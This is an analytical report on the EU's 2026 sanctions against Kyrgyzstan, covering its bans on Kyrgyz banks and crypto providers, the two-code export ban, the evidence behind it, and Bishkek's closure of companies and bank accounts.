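The EU's April ban on Keremet and Capital Bank took effect on 14 May, according to Akchabar's *EU sanctions against two Kyrgyz banks have officially taken effect* (2026). Akchabar expects problems mainly with international settlements, correspondent accounts and European counterparties. Keremet had been on the SDN List for more than a year, so it had presumably already suffered much of this damage.

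The EU groups the foreign banks it bans by what it thinks they have done. Most are listed for "significantly frustrating" the purpose of its sanctions, including a Laotian bank added in the same round. The draft annexes list Keremet and Capital Bank under a harsher heading, for institutions that support Russia's war of aggression, and they are the only banks listed there. The heading shows how seriously the Council takes the two cases, but the annex gives no reasons specific to either bank and doesn't show what evidence the Council has.

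In the same regulation, the EU delisted five institutions because they had closed loopholes, but none was Kyrgyz. According to the draft annexes, they were two rural banks in Heilongjiang, a Chinese province bordering Russia, and three banks in Tajikistan.

Kyrgyzstan compares poorly with Tajikistan here. The EU had sanctioned banks from both countries in its previous package, as the title of Fergana's *EU’s 19th Sanctions Package Includes Banks from Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan* indicates. The three Tajik banks got off the list about half a year after their bans began on 12 November 2025. The Kyrgyz banks from that package stayed on it, and the EU added two more. The Kyrgyz banks that stayed may have done less than the Tajik banks to satisfy the EU, or the EU may have had more against them. Either way, a bank could get off the list quickly by changing what it did, so requests to an ambassador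 look less promising.

### EcoIslamicBank

In its 21st sanctions package, adopted on 23 July 2026, the EU imposed a ban on one more Kyrgyz bank, EcoIslamicBank, which took effect on 13 August. Ismailov (2026), in *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, counts three Kyrgyz companies and several crypto platforms in the same package.

The stated ground for the ban differs from those used against Keremet and Capital Bank. Retail Banker International reports that the ban is tied to SPFS, the Russian central bank's system for sending payment instructions between banks. Russia relies on SPFS, which is roughly equivalent to the international SWIFT network, because many of its banks have lost access to SWIFT. A foreign bank that connects to SPFS can exchange payment orders directly with those Russian banks.

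The US Treasury had warned foreign banks, including Kyrgyz ones, in November 2024 that it might sanction them for joining SPFS and would treat any new connection as a red flag, according to the law firm Willkie (2024). The Treasury did not say that a bank had to have handled an arms payment. The EU takes a similar approach, so a connection can be enough to expose a bank to sanctions even if it uses SPFS for remittances or food imports.

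The Kyrgyz side complains that the EU published no evidence, and the regulation itself contains none. The July text of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) lists EcoIslamicBank in a single line with its name, country and a date. One recital covers the bank, three other financial institutions and fourteen crypto firms together, with only a general statement that such entities either connect to SPFS or help others get around sanctions.

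Even so, the charge against EcoIslamicBank is clearer than the one against Keremet. EcoIslamicBank is listed in the annex for SPFS users, and a bank is either connected to SPFS or not. It could produce technical records showing that it never connected, or disconnect and ask to be removed. The July regulation removed an Azerbaijani bank, Yelo Bank, from that annex little more than two months after its ban began, but does not explain why.

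The regulation also lets EU citizens and residents with money at EcoIslamicBank ask a member state for permission to withdraw it and close their accounts. They had three months from 13 August to apply, and the money must go to a bank in the EU or one owned by an EU bank. This provision covers only banks listed from July 2026 onwards, so it does not help depositors at Keremet or Capital Bank.

### A ban on a whole country's crypto firms

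In April 2026 the EU banned dealings with every crypto provider established in Russia. It explained in the regulation that Garantex's business had moved to other entities after the exchange was listed, and that further individual listings would probably lead to the creation of more successors.

Russian banks then moved to platforms in other countries, according to the July regulation. In response, the Council listed fourteen more crypto firms and created Article 5bc, which allows it to extend the April measure against Russia to third countries. Once the Council adds a country to the new Annex LVII, nobody bound by EU law may deal, directly or indirectly, with any crypto provider or trading platform established there. EU nationals who lived in the country before the relevant date are exempt.

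To list a country, the Council must find that the country has "systematically and persistently failed to prevent" crypto services that frustrate EU sanctions. The test is about the government's conduct, and the Council does not have to show that any particular exchange served Russians. Unlike the anti-circumvention tool for goods, the article does not expressly require the EU to have tried listing individual companies first.

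The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes the power more narrowly than the article does. Its *21st package of sanctions* calls the power a deterrent that would let the EU ban dealings with "any crypto provider used by Russia". Under the article, an exchange in a listed country would lose its European customers even if it had never had a Russian one.

A ban on Kyrgyz providers would also miss some of the important firms. TRM Labs found a cluster of Russia-linked exchanges that had started in Kyrgyzstan and had interfaces and software nearly identical to those of Garantex. One of them, ABCeX, appears in the July list as Nueva Cryptologia S.A.S. de C.V., a company name with a Latin American legal suffix. If the operator is established there, the ban would not apply to it, and the EU would still need to list it individually. The platforms listed in July had bases in six countries, including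 Georgia, Panama and the United Arab Emirates, so a firm that leaves Bishkek could operate from elsewhere.

The Council created Annex LVII in July without listing any countries in it. On 23 November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a 22nd sanctions package that includes what Powers (2026), in *EU proposes package of Russian sports sanctions, visa bans*, calls a crypto blockade of Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyzstan would be the first country listed in the annex, seven months after the country became the first target of the anti-circumvention tool.

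The ban would stop European companies and brokers from dealing with crypto providers registered in Kyrgyzstan, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЄС готує «удар» по схемі обходу Росією санкцій через Киргизстан*. It would not directly stop a Russian importer from paying a Chinese supplier using A7A5, because no European takes part in that payment. It would work by cutting Kyrgyz exchanges off from European customers and making exchanges elsewhere wary of tokens that have passed through Bishkek.

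All 27 member states have to agree to the ban, and they had not done so by the end of November. On 29 November, *ЕС может ввести ограничения против всего криптосектора Кыргызстана* (2026), an article in the newspaper Vecherny Bishkek, still described the ban as something the EU might impose.

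## 2026: the EU bans some exports to the whole country and Bishkek closes companies

David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, returned to Bishkek on 26 February 2026. He told reporters it was his second visit, after one in 2023, according to *EU values strong partnership with Kyrgyzstan* (2026), from the Kyrgyz state news agency Kabar.

In 2025 the EU special envoy had dealt with the government online. On 8 October he spoke with Daniyar Amangeldiev, who had been economy minister in 2023 and was now first deputy head of the cabinet. The envoy's side stressed transparency in trade, and the two men agreed to consider visits, according to Akchabar's *The EU discussed sanctions and economic cooperation with Kyrgyzstan* (2025). In the cabinet's account, published in 24.kg's *Daniyar Amangeldiev and EU Special Envoy discuss sanctions agenda*, Amangeldiev spoke of "strictly adhering to international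 obligations". That promised little, because EU sanctions do not bind Kyrgyzstan. Five weeks later, EU bans on dealing with the Kyrgyz banks Tolubay and Eurasian Savings Bank took effect.

### What O'Sullivan asked for

O'Sullivan thought the Kyrgyz liked his visits "about as much as a visit to the dentist", according to bne IntelliNews' *EU sanctions envoy arrives in Bishkek to warn Kyrgyzstan* (2026), which takes the quote from Euractiv. RFE/RL reports that he met officials from the central bank and the economic ministries.

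According to 24.kg's *EU Sanctions Envoy in Bishkek*, the envoy said the EU wanted Bishkek to stop European dual-use goods from going on to Russia, but was not asking Kyrgyzstan to stop trading with Russia and did not object to migrant workers sending money home. *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion* (Goedemans, 2026) quotes his claim that European metalworking tools and radios were entering Kyrgyzstan "with the sole purpose" of going on to Russia.

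The EU was watching about 80 product categories. *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny* (Bland, 2026) cites local coverage that splits them into about 50 found in Russian weapons and 30 industrial goods used to make weapons. The 50 are presumably the CHP list.

O'Sullivan also argued that stopping this trade would cost Kyrgyzstan nothing, because it was "an extremely narrow segment of trade" (quoted in Central Asian Light). That is plausible for the economy as a whole, since trade between the EU and Kyrgyzstan had reached about €3 billion and much of it was in other goods, such as cars. But a Bishkek trader who makes a living from machine tools would plainly lose money.

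The Kyrgyz side also asked the EU to take its banks off the sanctions list, as Kabar's *Kyrgyzstan, EU discuss removing Kyrgyz banks from sanction list* (2026) reports. It told O'Sullivan that commercial banks were checking transactions and blocking suspect ones. In return it wanted common criteria for judging risk, timely feedback and a joint action plan, according to mts.kg's *Kyrgyzstan and the European Union Held Talks on Sanctions*. Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan and the EU discussed removing local banks from the sanctions list* (2026) reports that it also wanted European suppliers to follow export-control rules conscientiously. This last request is fair, because in the Nova Proekt case the European machine-tool makers were better placed than Kyrgyz customs to notice the allegedly false buyer.

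During the visit, O'Sullivan said that the EU does not impose sanctions on countries, only on companies or banks. He also warned that the EU might restrict exports of certain goods to Kyrgyzstan. These statements are consistent only if banning exports to everyone in a country does not count as a sanction on that country. Such a ban would still affect local businesses that use those goods.

The ban had already been drafted. RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*, published earlier that month, describes a draft with the same two types of goods and the same trade figures as the final version. The figures covered the first ten months of 2025, so nothing Bishkek did after October could have improved them.

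Kyrgyzstan's best hope of avoiding the ban was a veto by a member state. RFE/RL's diplomatic sources thought Germany might oppose the ban to protect its machinery exporters. Instead, Hungary held up the whole package until Viktor Orbán's government lost an election in mid-April, according to *EU imposes "anti-circumvention" sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* (Thompson, 2026). The Council adopted the package on 23 April.

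### The two banned codes

EU exporters may no longer sell goods under two customs codes to Kyrgyzstan. Code 8457 10 covers machining centres for working metal, which can produce high-precision parts for weapons. Code 8517 62 covers machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or other data. The Council of the European Union links these machines to field communication networks and drone telemetry.

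The EU's press statement inaccurately described the banned goods as "computer numerical control machines" and "radios". The ban covers machining centres, which are only one kind of computer-controlled machine tool. Computer-controlled lathes, for example, have a different code. The other banned code, 8517 62, is much broader than radios and expressly includes switching and routing apparatus, the equipment that directs traffic on an office network or at an internet provider. The ban therefore affects a Kyrgyz internet company that buys European routers.

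The ban works well against the alleged Nova Proekt scheme. A European manufacturer can no longer sell a machining centre to any company in Bishkek, and EU customs officers can stop the machine without investigating the buyer. They can also stop machines that exporters declare for Kyrgyzstan but unload in Russia on the way. But the ban does not cover integrated circuits, so it would not have stopped the amplifier chips that RM Design sent to Izhevsk, even if they had come from Europe.

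### Testing the figures

The EU's published case rests on two trade figures and a judgment about the Kyrgyz government. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyz imports of CHP items from the EU were almost 800 percent higher than before the invasion, and Kyrgyz exports of CHP items to Russia were 1,200 percent higher.

Both figures cover all CHP items. RFE/RL applied them to the two banned products, and Thompson applied them to dual-use goods in general, but the regulation contains no separate figure for machining centres or data equipment. The Council asserts that imports of "such items" are high compared with pre-war levels but does not say how high.

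Amangeldiev objected that percentage growth "can also be misleading when initial volumes were very low". He is right about the arithmetic. Suppose Kyrgyzstan sent Russia $1 million of CHP items in ten months before the war. A thirteenfold increase would bring that to $13 million, and the extra $12 million would buy 40 machining centres at an assumed $300,000 each. If the starting figure was $10,000, the same increase would add $120,000, less than the price of one machining centre.

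Neither the regulation nor the parallel *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/508* (2026) gives the euro or dollar amounts that would show which example is closer, or names the pre-war year or years the Council used. The Council must have the amounts, since it calculated the percentages from them, and publishing them would have answered Amangeldiev directly.

Recorded Kyrgyz exports of integrated circuits to Russia rose from about $6,000 to $659,000 in 2022. That increase of nearly 11,000 percent is far larger than any in the regulation, but it started from a very small base, and the total was still less than the price of a few machine tools.

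The first percentage is also less striking when compared with the growth in European goods as a whole. Kyrgyz imports of all goods from the EU rose about twelvefold between 2021 and 2024, according to the Commission data cited by United24 Media, while CHP items were at nearly nine times their pre-war level in 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that CHP items grew somewhat less than European exports as a whole and were part of a general boom in sales to Kyrgyzstan. It also suggests that the reason to single them out is their use in weapons.

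The second percentage counts all CHP items that Kyrgyzstan recorded as exports to Russia, so it may include Chinese goods, which an EU export ban can't stop. It also leaves out unrecorded shipments, and there may be many of them. The true increase could be larger or smaller than 1,200 percent.

Amangeldiev's objection therefore leaves the size of the trade uncertain. A low base can make growth look large, but it does not explain why exports to Russia rose at all. The EU also did not have to prove that the trade was large in money terms, because the 2023 text allows a ban based on the type of goods or the systemic nature of the evasion, as well as on volume. The evidence the EU published makes a good case that the re-exports continued, but only a weak case that they were large.

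The Council found that, "despite multiple requests", Kyrgyzstan had "neither adopted nor enforced measures sufficient" to keep European CHP items from reaching Russia. This judgment about the government is harder to check, because the Council did not list the requests or say where existing controls, such as the export licence for dual-use goods, fell short. O'Sullivan had cited Kazakhstan in February as a country that had taken "significant measures" against the transit of military goods. Kazakhstan belongs to the same customs union, so the lack of customs checks on the road to Russia can't fully explain the difference between the two countries.

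### Too broad, too narrow, or aimed at the wrong country

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, well before the ban, President Sadyr Japarov called Western sanctions on Kyrgyz companies and banks "baseless" and an interference in Kyrgyzstan's internal affairs. Amangeldiev told the Financial Times early in 2026 that Bishkek would be ready to challenge a ban in court. Both statements appear in Thompson's report. Japarov was in Moscow to meet Vladimir Putin on the day of the announcement, according to the same report.

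Freedom for Eurasia and another campaign group, SCAP, welcomed the ban but wanted it to cover every high-priority product for which Kyrgyzstan has no "historically proven domestic market". They say customs data show turbojets, integrated circuits, lasers and other optical instruments reaching Russia by the same route.

The EU's own evidence helps the campaigners' case, because its percentages are for CHP items as a whole and so support a ban on the whole list about as well as a ban on two codes. The campaigners' test would also allow exports of goods that Kyrgyz firms have long bought for themselves, which may include some of the network equipment the EU has banned. But it would be hard on new industries, because a company that wanted to open Kyrgyzstan's first electronics factory could not show a historical market for its components.

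The EU may also have targeted a minor route. Thompson cites a February 2026 paper from Munich's Ifo Institute that identifies Turkey as the leading transit country for European military goods bound for Russia and lists China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates as other common routes. Goedemans cites a Bloomberg report that Russia gets up to 90 percent of its sanctioned technology imports from China.

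Neither finding clears Kyrgyzstan, since the legal test concerns the risk in one country and does not require it to be the worst. But both findings suggest limits to what the ban can achieve. Germany was thought likely to hesitate over machine sales to Bishkek, and Turkey is a far bigger customer for European industry, so a similar ban on Turkey would presumably meet much stronger resistance. Thompson and Goedemans both treat Kyrgyzstan as a test case for using the tool elsewhere. Testing it there puts little European trade at risk, but Russian buyers can easily get goods through other countries instead.

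### Three more companies

The EU kept listing individual traders after the ban. Its July package added three Bishkek-registered companies, Nova Proekt, Rama Group and Shisan, to Annex IV. Ismailov notes that the listing restricts related technical and financial services as well as sensitive goods.

The EU added Nova Proekt to Annex IV 25 months after the US Treasury put it on the SDN List in June 2024. By then the April ban had stopped direct European sales of machining centres to the company. The Annex IV listing still matters for other dual-use goods, including the computer-controlled lathes that the ban does not cover.

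The public case against Rama Group and Shisan is less detailed. The Council said that the 51 entities it added to the annex had supported Russia's military-industrial complex, and that those outside the EU had helped circumvent export restrictions on goods such as microelectronics and machine tools. It did not specify there what either Bishkek company shipped or to whom.

### Bishkek closes companies

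The EU paired the ban with a full-day seminar in Bishkek on 9 June to train banks, exporters, logistics operators and crypto businesses. The trainers included Commission officials and compliance staff from major banks and transport companies, according to EEAS's *EU Sanctions Seminar on 9 June 2026 in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan* (2026). Bland lists sessions on financial sanctions, dual-use goods, penalties and suspicious trade flows.

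By then Bishkek had begun to act against companies it considered risky. The official in charge is Bakyt Sydykov, the economy minister and the president's special representative on sanctions. The second post lets him convene government departments, the National Bank and commercial banks, but it also requires him to police the trade he is responsible for promoting as minister.

In June Sydykov said that Kyrgyzstan had liquidated 50 companies that might have taken part in high-risk transactions. He said it had done so at the request of American, European and British bodies after consulting them, Azattyk, RFE/RL's Kyrgyz service, reported. This was a considerable change from Japarov's speech at the UN nine months earlier, when the government was calling the sanctions interference.

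Describing the 50 companies as "liquidated" may have been premature. Ismailov says they were ordered to cease operations. More than four months later, the economy ministry counted 52 companies that had stopped work by 20 October, according to BlackSeaNews' *У Киргизстані через ризик санкцій припинили роботу понад 50 компаній*. Either the authorities closed almost no other companies over the summer, or some of the original 50 took months to shut down.

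The pace then seems to have picked up. At a meeting on 2 October, officials reported that they had analysed about 40 companies and sent the files on 16 of them to court. The courts had yet to consider the 16 cases, according to K-News' *В Кыргызстане ликвидируют ещё 16 компаний из-за санкционных рисков* (2026), although its headline says that Kyrgyzstan will liquidate the companies. Azattyk reported that by the end of October the government was working on the forced closure of 57 companies. These probably include the 16.

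Liquidation ends a company's legal existence, so the company can no longer sign contracts or hold a bank account. Liquidation does not stop the owner from registering another company. Prosecuting owners would be a stronger deterrent, but the closure announcements mention no criminal cases.

The government has not disclosed the names, owners or sectors of the first 50 companies, so outsiders can't check whether any are on Western lists or whether they were active traders rather than dormant shells. The 50 may include Nova Proekt, Rama Group and Shisan, which the EU listed in July, in which case the EU was listing companies that the government had already told to stop. Otherwise, the government had missed three firms, one of which had been on a public American list for two years.

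The legal basis for dissolving companies is also unclear. Western sanctions are not part of Kyrgyz law, so a court will need some other reason, such as unlicensed exports. The October announcement refers only to the procedure laid down in Kyrgyz law.

### Accounts at the state banks

Two state-owned banks, Eldik Bank and ABank, have dropped far more companies than the government has closed. By June they had ended relations with more than 130, according to Radio Azattyk's *Два госбанка Кыргызстана разорвали отношения со 130 компаниями из-за санкционных рисков*. By 21 October they had decided to stop servicing more than 240 accounts, according to Azattyk's *Санкциялык тобокелдиктен улам мамлекеттик банктар 240тан ашуун эсепти тейлөөнү токтотту*. Kabar's *Мамлекеттик банктар 284 компания менен кызматташууну токтотту* (2026) puts the total at 284 companies since the start of the year.

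| 2026 | Government action against companies | Cut off by the two state banks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 50 liquidated or told to close | More than 130 companies | Azattyk, Radio Azattyk |
| 2 October | 16 files sent to court | About 226 companies | K-News |
| 20–21 October | 52 had stopped work | More than 240 accounts | BlackSeaNews, Azattyk |
| End of October | 57 forced closures under way | – | Azattyk |
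| 5 November | – | 284 companies | Kabar |

Eldik Bank accounts for 169 of the 284 and ABank for 115. The total adds the two banks' figures, so a company with accounts at both may be counted twice. The banks were checking another 41. They dropped about 58 companies in the five weeks to 5 November, compared with roughly 95 between June and the start of October.

Closing a bank account affects a part of the trade that customs officers can't see. If only the contract and the money go through Bishkek, the bank may be the only Kyrgyz institution with any record of the deal. Once the account is closed, the trader can't use it to collect roubles from a Russian buyer or pay a supplier in China.

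Some of the 284 companies are probably honest importers. After what happened to Keremet, a cautious bank may prefer dropping a customer to investigating it. Other companies may have moved their accounts to a private bank.

### Two blacklists

Bishkek has two plans that would make moving harder. In September Sydykov said commercial banks would set up a shared register of sanctioned people and companies and bar them from the entire Kyrgyz banking system, Radio Azattyk reported. This would stop a sanctioned company from trying one bank after another, but it would do less against an unlisted firm that took over the same customers.

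The government's own list, which officials discussed on 2 October, is meant to catch such firms. It would cover people and companies with a higher sanctions risk, and officials would check their foreign trade and business partners before a transaction goes through. K-News reported that approval would come within days, but on 5 November an interagency group was still considering how to identify companies and use the list, according to Kabar. Neither report gives the criteria for listing a company or a way to appeal, and a company that loses its bank account because of a secret or mistaken entry would need both.

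The state banks are also bringing in Kroll, an international consultancy, to assess their sanctions checks. Japarov had earlier proposed an independent audit of the country's banks to prove that they complied with sanctions. Kroll's assessment would be more useful to foreign banks if Bishkek published it, but it would still be a review of how the banks check their customers rather than an audit of the payments they have already made.

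This did not satisfy the European Commission, which proposed its ban on dealings with Kyrgyz crypto firms on 23 November, less than three weeks after Bishkek announced the figure of 284. The EU had justified its April ban with trade flows, but Bishkek had counted closed companies and accounts, and the October and November announcements included no trade figures.

The EU's published figures end in October 2025, six months before the ban, so they can't show its effect. A fall in direct European sales of machining centres to Kyrgyzstan would not show much, because those sales are now illegal. A better test would be whether European exports of the same machines to Turkey, Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan rose after April, and whether Kyrgyzstan began buying more of them from China.
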